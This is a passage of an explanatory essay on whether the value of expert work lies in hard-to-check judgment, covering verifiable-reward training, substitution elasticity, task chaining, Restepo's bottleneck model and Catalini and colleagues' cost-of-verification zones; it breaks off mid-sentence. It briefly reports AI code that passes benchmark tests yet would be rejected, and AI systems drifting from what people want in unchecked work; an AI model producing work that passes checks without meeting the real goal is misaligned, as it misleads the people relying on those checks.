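# Does the value of expert work lie in the parts that are hard to check?

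## The claim, and what checkable and valuable mean

Expert work is work that takes long training or experience to do well, such as medicine, engineering, law and scientific research. Economists who study how technology changes expert work usually look at tasks rather than whole jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) starts from the premise that "every job is a bundle of tasks", and a machine may take over some of those tasks and leave the rest. Much of the recent discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) and work divides tasks by how checkable they are. Work is checkable if someone can test its result against a stated standard quickly, cheaply and with little dispute. Some work is more checkable than other work, and a good deal of expert work is hard to check. If AI makes the checkable part cheap, where does the value of expert work lie?

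Suppose a clinic asks for a better appointment plan because patients wait too long and many miss their visits. Someone first has to decide that appointments are the problem, when it could also be a shortage of nurses or a phone line that nobody answers. Someone then defines a good plan: no doctor is booked in two rooms at once, urgent cases are seen within two days, and the average wait is as short as possible. A person or a computer works out a plan that fits this description. Some months later, someone judges whether patients are better off.

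The job has four parts: choosing the problem, specifying what would solve it, carrying out the solution and judging the result. A specification is a statement of what a good plan must satisfy, precise enough to check the plan against. Execution is carrying out the solution once the problem and the standard are fixed. Judgment covers choosing problems, specifying success, and evaluating results where no stated standard settles the matter. Taste is the part of judgment that ranks problems, ideas or results by worth before anyone knows how they will turn out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people commonly use "judgment" for several distinct things, including setting goals, and that cheaper prediction raises the value of human judgment for some tasks and lowers it for others.

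Specifying is the part people most easily overlook. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy (2026) describes an app whose users signed in with a Google account and paid through a separate service, Stripe. The AI agent that wrote the code matched payments to accounts by email address. People often use different addresses for the two, so some customers would have paid and received nothing. The design needed one permanent ID per user, and a person had to insist on it.

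### Two claims about where the value lies

One claim is that the value of expert work is concentrated in judgment. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software work into deciding, executing and delivering. He puts execution at "maybe one-third" of the work to begin with, and argues that AI compresses only that third, while effort moves from building things to evaluating them. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) makes a similar argument from economics. He argues that automation lowers the value of the skills it replaces and raises the value of those it can't, such as management, strategy and research taste, because they become the bottleneck.

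In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) agree about execution. They expect income to move to whoever can verify what AI produces and accept liability for it. But they don't think judgment itself is safe, because they expect AI systems to acquire much of the judgment that other economists reserve for people.

The rival claim is that the checkable part is most of the job, or soon will be. Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI, has a long-term goal of automating "all valuable work in the economy". That includes long tasks without clear criteria for success, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'*. Mercor (2025), which sells training data, compares filing taxes once with teaching a model to file them forever. Both companies make their money from the change they predict. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*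 (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), OpenAI reportedly expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine" that trains on recordings of professionals at work.

Others expect judgment itself to become checkable. Karpathy thinks that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggests a council of AI judges even for writing. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that documents of every kind will come with a checklist for accuracy, consistency and even novelty, marked off by several AI models. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) is about what happens to organisations once evaluating work is as easy as producing it.

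The two camps overlap more than this suggests. In the same conversation, Karpathy also said that people must, for now, supply the taste, judgment and specification. Some of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and some, as the different senses of "value" below suggest, is about what words mean.

### What makes work checkable

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, listed five properties that make a task easy to check:

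- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Graded reward: the check ranks solutions to the same problem from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

The computed appointment plan does well on most of these. A program can check in a moment whether a doctor is double-booked, test a million plans in an afternoon, and rank them by expected waiting time. The plan does worst on noise, because expected waiting time is a stand-in for what the clinic wants, and a plan could shorten the average by making a few very sick people wait for weeks. The question of whether patients are better off does badly on all five. It takes months to find out, the clinic can try only one or two plans,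 a flu season can hide the effect, and doctors may disagree about what "better off" means. To check whether appointments were the right problem to work on, the clinic would have to know what would have happened if it had hired two nurses instead.

Noise matters even in software, the usual example of checkable work. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that many AI-written code changes that pass a benchmark's tests would not be accepted into the real project. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites this result as a reason to distrust pass-or-fail scores.

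Checkability also depends on what the checker has to work with. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition maths problem, but Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that marking a bare answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. People can therefore make work more checkable by preparing for it, and Wei gives answer keys and test suites as examples. Preparing them also takes judgment, but only once, before the checking starts. According to an account of Mechanize's working methods, a single engineer thinks up each training task, builds its automatic grader and makes sure the company understands why the task is hard for current models.

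### Training on verifiable rewards

Wei's interest in checking comes from the way developers now train AI models. A verifiable reward is a training signal that an automatic check of the output supplies, in place of a person's opinion. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Developers collect problems that a program can grade, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model produces several attempts at each problem, often with long written reasoning.
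3. The program grades every attempt.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers a little, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The cycle starts again, with the slightly changed model.

The answer key is available only in training, and developers hope that the skill carries over to new problems that have no key. According to a review by Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), training with answer keys became the main new stage in building language models in 2025, and models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how.

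The method needs a great many attempts because a model learns so little from each one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) per competition maths problem, and a later version about 23,000. A bare pass or fail on all that text carries at most one bit of information. A developer can run millions of checks that take a second each, but the method is hardly usable when a check takes a year, as with a company's or a clinic's strategy. Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, sums up the requirement as the model being able to practise, which means it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

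Wei draws "verifier's law" from this: the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. Wei reasons that a model learns most when it can take many training steps with plenty of signal in each, and the five properties supply both. The mechanism is sound, though "proportional" is loose because Wei offers no scale for either quantity. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but also that benchmarks which are hard to check rarely become popular. The record therefore consists almost entirely of checkable tasks, and we can't learn much from it about how AI would have done on tasks that are hard to check.

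Better evidence came in spring 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two huge software projects whose results were easy to check. With an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. Greenblatt found that their taste and judgment were poor in many domains and were improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. Wei's law predicts this pattern, though training is only part of the cause. Easy checks also help while the agent is working. It writes its own tests, sees what fails and tries again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

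Checkability isn't enough for AI to do a task well, either. Karpathy recalls that GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor, largely because someone at OpenAI had put a lot of chess games into the training data. He concludes that models excel at tasks that are verifiable and that their developers care about. The law also doesn't imply that AI must fail at work that is hard to check. AI may learn such work by imitation, or by carrying over skills from work that is easy to check, though these routes are less dependable.

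### Hard to do, hard to check

How hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check vary separately, though people often treat "hard" as one property. All four combinations of easy or hard to do and easy or hard to check occur.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to do | Putting one patient into a free slot | Proposing that everyone eat only bison and broccoli |
| Hard to do | Finding the two primes behind a very large number | Building a company |

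The diet is Wei's example. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. The large number comes from cryptography. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that internet security rests on problems whose solutions are practically impossible to find but take a split second to confirm. Todd gives the example of companies, which involve many decisions with no obviously correct answer and whose success takes years to show.

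Where a task belongs in the table depends on what one wants to check. Wei puts a website like Instagram among the things that are hard to build and easy to verify, because any layperson can see whether it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but even experts struggle to tell whether the site leaks passwords. It is usually easy to confirm a security hole once somebody has pointed it out, but very hard to confirm that there are none. Similarly, it is trivial to confirm that the appointment plan double-books nobody, but confirming that no other plan has a shorter average wait can be as hard as finding the plan, unless it comes with a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm the claim with less work.

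### Five meanings of value

"Value" is at least as ambiguous as "hard". Suppose the clinic's project takes 100 hours. A senior physician spends 20 of them on judgment at $150 an hour, and an analyst spends 80 on execution at $50 an hour. The physician would have accepted $100 an hour, but she can charge more because there are few like her. From these invented figures, we can calculate what the judgment is worth in five ways, each with a different result.

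| Meaning | What it measures | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Judgment's part of the working time | 20 of 100 hours, or 20% |
| Cost share | Judgment's part of the total spending | $3,000 of $7,000, or 43% |
| Marginal product | What one more hour of judgment would add | Perhaps $400 in shorter waits |
| Scarcity rent | Pay above what it takes to get the physician to come | $50 an hour, or $1,000 |
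| Value to society | Everyone's gain, less what the work uses up | $54,000, if patients gain $60,000 |

The last line subtracts $6,000 rather than $7,000 because the physician's rent is a transfer of money and doesn't use up any resources. Most of the $54,000 goes to patients and isn't part of anyone's pay. The whole project produces that amount, so it doesn't measure the value of the judgment alone.

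These measures don't always move together. If software did the analyst's part for $100, judgment's share of the cost would rise from 43% to 97%, but the physician would still earn $3,000. A headline saying "97% of the value now lies in judgment" would be true of the cost share, but it wouldn't mean that the physician was better off.

The people in the dispute mostly don't say which sense of "valuable" they mean. AI as Normal Technology puts execution at a third of software work, which most naturally means a third of the effort or hours. PYMNTS reports that Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu sized the company's market by adding up all wages, roughly $60 trillion a year, which is a measure of cost. Catalini and colleagues write about rents. Todd is concerned with what a skill will earn, which in a competitive market is close to its marginal product. Execution could easily account for most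 of the wage bill and judgment for most of the rent, in which case both camps would be right.

### Why judgment has no single share

Even with the meaning settled, "the share of the value that is due to judgment" has no unique answer when a job needs both inputs. Let *J* be hours of judgment and *E* hours of execution, and suppose the number of missed visits the clinic avoids each month is

*V* = *J* × *E*.

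With 4 hours of judgment and 10 of execution, the clinic avoids 40. If either is removed, it avoids none, so each seems to account for all 40, and the two shares add up to 200%.

If we add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the visits it adds, the last one gets all the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to average each input's credit over all possible orders, which here gives each input 20 visits. This is a reasonable way to divide a bill, but the result depends on how we count the inputs. If we list the clinic's electricity as a third necessary input, judgment's share drops from a half to a third, even though nothing in the clinic has changed.

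We can calculate what one more hour of judgment adds. Four hours of judgment and ten of execution avoid 4 × 10 = 40 missed visits. Adding an hour of judgment raises the total to 5 × 10 = 50, which is 10 more, while adding an hour of execution instead raises it to 4 × 11 = 44, which is only 4 more. If the two cost the same, a manager with money for one more hour would avoid more missed visits by buying judgment.

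Multiplying each input's marginal product by its hours doesn't generally give its share of the output. Here that gives 4 × 10 for judgment and 10 × 4 for execution, or 80 visits in all, twice what there is to divide. The shares add up to the total output in one special case, when doubling both inputs exactly doubles the output, and economists rely on that case when they split national income between labor and capital. Even then, the calculation values every hour at what the last hour added, so it doesn't measure the loss from having no judgment at all, which for the clinic would still be every visit.

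The marginal value of an hour of judgment can depend on whether the hour is added or removed. If every 4 hours of judgment could use exactly 10 hours of execution and no more, a fifth hour of judgment alone would add nothing, but losing the fourth would lead to 10 more missed visits. The marginal value also applies only to the current amounts of judgment and execution. In the clinic where the two multiply, an extra hour of judgment would avoid 10 missed visits with 10 hours of execution available, and 100 with 100 hours. Inputs that raise each other's value in this way are complements.

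## How cheaper execution changes the value of judgment

In a clinic where the number of missed visits avoided equals *J* × *E*, cheaper execution makes each hour of judgment worth more but doesn't raise judgment's share of spending, because a manager who wants a given result at the lowest cost always spends the same amount on both inputs. If execution becomes 100 times cheaper, the manager buys 100 times as much of it per hour of judgment. In general, whether judgment's share rises depends on how readily one input replaces the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

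### Judgment's share of the cost

Let *w* be the price of an hour of judgment and *p* the price of an hour of execution. When execution becomes 1% cheaper relative to judgment, a firm that keeps its costs down uses about σ% more execution for each hour of judgment. If σ is the same at all prices, then

*E* / *J* = *k* × (*p* / *w*)^(−σ),

where *k* is a fixed number that depends on the job. The firm spends *p* × *E* on execution and *w* × *J* on judgment, so multiplying both sides by *p* / *w* gives the ratio of the two cost shares:

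(*p* × *E*) / (*w* × *J*) = *k* × (*p* / *w*)^(1 − σ).

Suppose a $100 job consists of $80 of execution and $20 of judgment, a ratio of 4. Execution then becomes 100 times cheaper, while the price of judgment stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the firm uses 10 times as much execution per hour of judgment (the square root of 100) at a hundredth of the price. The ratio falls by a factor of 10 to 0.4, and judgment's share of the cost rises from 20% to 1/1.4, or about 71%. If σ is 1, the firm uses 100 times as much execution per hour of judgment, which exactly offsets the lower price, so judgment's share stays at 20%. If σ is 2, the firm uses 10,000 times as much, the ratio rises to 400, and judgment's share falls to about 0.25%.

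The same fall in the price of execution can therefore make judgment most of the total cost or almost none of it, depending on σ. If "value" means share of total cost, anyone who claims that value will shift to judgment has to assume that σ is below 1.

In the clinic, σ is low if extra appointment plans are useless until someone has decided what makes a plan good. It is high if the clinic can simulate a thousand plans and keep the best one instead of paying the physician to think about which are worth trying. This kind of trial and error needs a quick and trustworthy check, so σ probably differs from job to job and may well be highest where results are easiest to check.

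### Why a larger share can go with less spending

The table follows the same $100 job after execution has become 100 times cheaper, for the same amount of output.

| σ | Judgment's share | Cost of the whole job | Spending on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | $20.80 | $20.00 |
| 0.5 | 71% | $7.84 | $5.60 |
| 1 | 20% | $2.51 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25% | $1.25 | Less than a cent |

The job still needs as much judgment as before only when σ is 0, which means that the two inputs are used in fixed proportions. When σ is 0.5, judgment's share of the total cost more than triples, but spending on judgment falls by 72% because the firm replaces some judgment with cheap execution.

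For people with good judgment to earn more in total, customers would have to order about 3.6 times as many jobs at $7.84 as they did at $100. In general, total spending on judgment rises if demand is more elastic than σ, which here means that each 1% fall in price brings in more than 0.5% more orders. One clinic doesn't need four appointment plans, but clinics that could never afford one might now order it. If orders rise a lot and few people can supply the judgment, much of the extra spending will go into higher pay rather than more hours, as Catalini, Hui and Wu expect for people who verify AI's work.

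Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker can then make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If customers buy far more calculators at the lower price, the firm hires. Workers do worst when automation saves only a little. If a machine does the $80 of execution for $72, the workers who did it lose the whole $80, while the price of the job falls only to $92 and attracts few new customers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them.

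Wages can also rise across a whole economy while labor's share of output falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a fall in labor's share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

### Spotting improvements and knowing what to do

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgment into two kinds. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgment is the ability to know what to do once the facts are established, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis. They find that cheaper execution always raises the value of opportunity judgment, but does not always raise the value of payoff judgment.

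In their model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ (gamma), carries it out, and gains *M*, which is the value of the improvement minus the cost of the effort. The work ends the first time the worker spots nothing. Let *V* be the expected gain from the whole process. With probability γ the worker gains *M* and is then back at the start, with *V* still to come, so

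*V* = γ × (*M* + *V*), which gives *V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ).

A worker with γ = 0.5 can expect to gain *M* in total, and a worker with γ = 0.9 can expect 9*M*. A tool that makes execution cheaper raises *M*. If it doubles *M*, the expected gain rises by the original *M* for the first worker and by nine times that for the second. The better judge benefits more because they find nine improvements on average before running out of ideas, and the tool raises the gain from each one.

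The gap between the two workers doubles, but the ratio stays at nine to one. The result depends on the tool not changing γ, which Agrawal and his co-authors assume for simplicity. A tool that also spotted improvements and raised everyone's γ to 0.9 would eliminate the better judge's advantage.

Payoff judgment is the probability α that a physician can name a treatment for the condition she has diagnosed, and it is worth most when the diagnosis is right. An AI tool makes a right diagnosis more likely for a given amount of effort, but it also gives the physician a reason to make less effort. Suppose she gets 80% of diagnoses right when she spends an hour on each. With the tool, she would get 82% right with an hour's work and 75% with none, and she decides that the extra seven percentage points aren't worth an hour. She is better off because she has the hour to herself, but she gets fewer diagnoses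 right than before, so her knowledge of treatments is worth a little less.

Payoff judgment therefore complements the tool only if success becomes more likely even though the user puts in less effort. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this happens in their medical example, where the AI adds a fixed boost and each further bit of effort is harder for the physician than the last. In another version of the model, where each bit of effort is equally hard, the physician cuts her effort by just enough to leave her success rate unchanged. The tool then only saves her effort, and a physician with excellent payoff judgment gains no more from it than one with mediocre payoff judgment.

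There is very little evidence on this, and Agrawal and his co-authors know of hardly any study that measures execution skill and the two kinds of judgment separately. The exception they give is a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, which randomly assigned an AI tool to participants in a university debate competition. The tool improved the clarity of less skilled debaters and the credibility, rhetoric and refutation of more skilled ones. Agrawal and his co-authors suggest that clarity depends on execution and the other qualities on judgment. This match is loose, because rhetoric surely depends partly on execution too.

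The model also predicts that a tool first narrows pay differences between workers and later widens them. At first the tool mostly makes up for weak execution. A worker with half the execution skill gets twice the boost. As the tool improves, differences in opportunity judgment matter more. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find the same pattern in many of the cases they study. If they are right, we can't infer much about later effects from the early workplace studies in which AI helped the weakest workers most.

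### What workers do with the time they save

When execution takes less time, people also have more time for everything else. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies how this affects jobs in which every task has to go well. The O-ring was the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used the name for production in which output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

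Suppose a worker divides the day equally among five tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets, and the job's output is the product of the five qualities. If machines take over two of the tasks, the worker can spend 5/3 as much time on each of the other three, so the product of those three qualities rises by a factor of (5/3)^3, or about 4.6. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. If the machines do their two tasks as well as the worker did, the output of the whole job rises by the same factor. Output wouldn't fall even if the machines did each task slightly less than half as well.

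The effect doesn't keep growing as more tasks are automated. If the machines are as good as the worker used to be, automating one task multiplies output by 2.4, two by 4.6, three by 6.25, and four by only 5. A worker with a single task left does it five times as well as before, so a machine that only matches the worker's old standard would do it worse.

That makes the last human task hard to automate if only quality counts. But firms also have a financial reason to automate it, because they can then stop paying the wage. Imas points out that a firm has much more reason to spend $10 million on automating the only task that still needs a person than on automating one of twenty such tasks. A reader commenting on that essay predicts that office workers will become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

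The size of the focus effect depends on how much extra time improves the work. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the three remaining tasks in the example improve by a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.6. Some judgment hardly improves with time. A physician who can already see that the clinic's real problem is a shortage of nurses won't see it more clearly after another hour.

Even where the focus effect is strong, it concerns the value of each worker and is little guide to the number of workers. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that this is one of two possibilities. Lawyers who no longer review documents may spend the time on strategy and attract more clients with a better and cheaper service, or there may be less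 legal work and fewer lawyers.

### When AI takes the steps that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a firm might give AI even the tasks that people do better, which the argument so far has assumed people would keep. When AI carries out several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the result of the last one. Having a person do one of the middle steps breaks the chain and adds another check.

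Suppose a report takes three steps: fetching the data, choosing a comparison, and writing up the result. AI gets the fetching and the writing right 95% of the time, but chooses a good comparison only 60% of the time. A person needs 15 minutes to check a piece of AI work, and the AI starts again whenever the check finds a fault. A person can choose the comparison in 10 minutes. If AI chose it and a person checked that step separately, the checking would take 15/0.6 = 25 minutes on average, so the step, considered by itself, should go to the person.

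If the person chooses the comparison and AI does the other two steps, the data and the write-up each need a separate check of about 16 minutes, which brings the total to about 42 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the finished report, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 54%. At 15 minutes per check, the expected time is 15/0.54, or about 28 minutes. Letting AI choose the comparison therefore saves about a third of the person's time, even though AI chooses correctly only 60% of the time.

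Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on which tasks people already hand to AI. The tasks AI does tend to be next to each other in a workflow, and AI is more likely to do a step where it also does the neighboring ones. For most occupations, the researchers had to ask a language model what order the tasks come in, but they got similar results for business processes whose order practitioners had written down. These are correlations, and the pattern may arise because neighboring tasks resemble each other. The researchers also compared similar steps across different workflows, which makes that explanation less likely.

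The saving depends on a bad comparison being as easy to catch in the final check as a wrong figure. Demirer and co-authors assume that checking a report takes the same effort however many AI steps came before it. This is reasonable when those steps are execution, but much less reasonable when they are judgment, because a report can contain no errors and still answer the wrong question. How much judgment AI takes over in this way therefore depends on how hard that judgment is to check.

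### Who else could do the remaining work

Pay for the judgment that remains also depends on how many people can supply it. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two kinds of American clerk who both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Computers later took over much of that work. The wages below are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
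| Wage, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) |
| Workers, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down 32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting clerks lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people can do. Computers took over the harder parts of inventory clerks' work, such as computing prices, which left counting and stacking that almost anyone can do. Removing the inexpert part of a job raises pay and shrinks the pool of qualified workers, while removing the expert part lowers pay and enlarges the pool.

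To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They treated rare words that belong to one recognizable field as a sign that a task requires expertise. They report that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%, and that employment moved in the opposite direction to wages. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks shrank.

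Some of the evidence goes beyond before-and-after comparison, though it isn't experimental. Autor and Thompson used the 1977 descriptions alone to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared, and this predicted which occupations' wages would rise and which would fall over the next four decades. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because each clerk got more done and employers didn't need that much more accounting.

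Cheap execution therefore raises the pay for judgment only where judgment is the expert part of the job. Judgment is the expert part of a physician's work, because few people have the training, but it may not be the expert part of commercial translation. If AI produces the translation and a person only decides whether it reads well, many more people can do the job, and pay could fall even though only judgment remains. The vocabulary measure may also miss some judgment, since "decide which problem matters most" is an expert task described in very common words.

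Firms can also change which tasks each job includes. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a job's wage changes with its most expert task, as long as the market price of each level of expertise stays the same. He also finds that keeping tasks bundled together can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In the clinic, the analyst would lose his job while the physician kept hers.

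### Weak links and the missing estimate

Economists who study growth apply the case of σ below 1 to the whole economy and call the tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. When σ is below 1, output stays limited even if every task but one is in unlimited supply. In the $100 job with σ = 0.5, even free execution would leave a cost of $4, so a dollar could never buy more than 25 times as much output as before. Making execution 100 times cheaper would already let a dollar buy about half that much.

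In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) offer computers as evidence for weak links. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. A falling share is what σ below 1 implies when an input becomes very cheap. But the share had risen from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, cheaper machines lower the machines' share, while giving machines new tasks raises it.

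Jones and Tonetti assume in their calculations that σ between tasks is 0.3. They base this on estimates for capital and labor, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7 in the studies they cite. Nobody seems to have estimated σ between execution and judgment. If it lay in the same range, judgment's share in the $100 job would rise from 20% to between 50% and 86%. But there is no strong reason to think it does, because a single firm that can test a thousand cheap attempts may be able to cut back on judgment far more than an economy can cut back on labor.

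An estimate would require records of how much firms spend on each input before and after execution becomes cheaper, but payrolls don't separate the hours a physician spends on judgment from the rest of her day. It would help to have the data Gans calls for, on how workers divide their time among tasks before and after their employers adopt AI and on the quality of the tasks that remain.

Weak links limit growth as well as prices. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on Jones to argue that even very rapid AI progress will raise economic growth only modestly in the medium term. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only after the last weak links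 are automated.

Their account of the past is less reassuring for people who hope their work will remain a weak link. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, American productivity growth since then would have been 87% lower. Most of the growth came from giving machines work that had previously required people.

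### If machines take over the bottleneck

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where that process ends. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is ever more of that work or its price rises without limit. His examples include energy production, science and decision making.

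Restrepo proves that under these assumptions the economy ends up automating every bottleneck. Suppose judgment were the one bottleneck left to people. As computing grew, an hour of judgment would become more and more valuable, as those who argue for judgment expect. But a machine could supply the same hour with a finite amount of computing. Once the hour's rising value exceeded the value of that computing, firms would automate it.

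From then on, the cost of computing limits pay. Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of the physician's judgment could earn the clinic $60 in another use. Before a machine could do the work, her hour might have been worth $400, because no one else could supply it. Now nobody will pay her more than $60, however much execution there is for her to direct, because her work adds to the machines' output instead of multiplying it. The limit applies even to work that only people do, because firms would switch to computing if people earned more than it cost.

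Labor's share of income then shrinks toward zero as computing grows, but total wages don't fall below their level before AI. Restrepo argues that they can't because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This protects workers as a whole, though not each of them, and Restrepo notes that it can fail if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources.

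Restrepo and Jones agree that scarce judgment can be very valuable while machines can't supply it. In Restrepo's model, how that period ends depends on what is holding automation back. If AI could already do the work but computing is too scarce, the physician's pay changes gradually. If computing is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, her pay can keep rising until someone finds it, then drop from $400 to $60 at once.

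## What checking costs and how that affects pay

In Restrepo's model, the physician's pay drops to $60 once a machine can supply her judgment. But the clinic first has to establish that the machine's judgment is as good as hers, which may be expensive. Catalini and colleagues build their model around that cost. They disagree with Restrepo and argue that the economy will still need people when machines can do all the work, because someone has to verify the results and take responsibility for them.

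### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model compares two costs for every task. One is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = *H* / (*C* × *K*)

*H* is the task's entropy, roughly the number of hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on. *C* is computing power, and *K* is the knowledge AI can draw on, both public (such as scientific papers) and private (such as a firm's records). Doubling either *C* or *K* halves the cost. A firm automates the task once this cost falls below the wage of a person who could do it.

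The other is the cost of having an expert check the result:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until it is clear whether the work was good, and *S* is the expert's experience, which helps her predict the outcome. A firm pays for the check only if it costs less than *B*, the firm's spending limit for checking that task.

Suppose the clinic's physician earns $1,200 per working day and has an experience of 10, meaning she can judge a result in a tenth of the time it takes to become clear. AI rewrites the clinic's appointment reminders, and the clinic can see within a day how many patients respond. AI also draws up a plan for a second site, and the clinic will need three years to find out whether the plan is good.

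| | Reminders | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback delay | 1 working day | 750 working days |
| Cost to verify | $1,200 × 1 / 10 = $120 | $1,200 × 750 / 10 = $90,000 |

If the clinic will spend up to $5,000 on each check, it will check the reminders but not the plan. To check the plan within budget at the same wage, it would need an expert with 18 times the physician's experience, but such an expert would charge more. If an expert with four times the experience charges eight times the wage, their check costs twice as much.

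Catalini and colleagues count the whole three years, even though the physician does other work in that time, because whoever vouches for a result is responsible for it until the outcome is known. That is a rough way to price responsibility. She could vouch for fifty plans at once, and the formula leaves out how likely each plan is to fail and how much a failure would cost, which determine her risk. The $90,000 is therefore weaker evidence of what a check would cost than of the plan being harder to check.

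### Four zones of work

The two costs divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Rewriting the reminders |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Planning the second site |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Drawing blood from a frightened child |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Restoring trust between two feuding departments |

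Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, because they expect firms to use AI there anyway. The firm saves money immediately, and other people may bear much of the damage later. One of their examples is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses.

Suppose the clinic has 100 tasks, of which 40 are in the Safe Industrial Zone, 30 in the Runaway Risk Zone, 20 in the Human Artisan Zone and 10 in the Pure Tacit Zone. AI can do 70 of them cheaply, and people can afford to check 60. The difference of 10 percentage points is the measurability gap. The verifiable share is the 40% of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. With enough computing power, AI can do all 100 cheaply, but people can still afford to check only 60, so the gap grows to 40 points.

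The gap is a poor measure of the danger. It equals the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone minus those in the Human Artisan Zone. The clinic's gap is therefore only 10 points, even though AI can cheaply do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap differs from the size of the Runaway Risk Zone, but still use the gap to calculate how fast AI systems drift away from what people want. If a clinic had more artisan tasks than risky ones, the calculated drift would be zero, however many tasks went unchecked.

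### Fewer juniors to train

Catalini and colleagues predict that human checking will erode in two ways, and they call the first the "missing junior loop". People learn to check work by doing it, so if AI takes over the work of beginners, fewer of them will become experts. In the simplified version of the model, experience changes each year by

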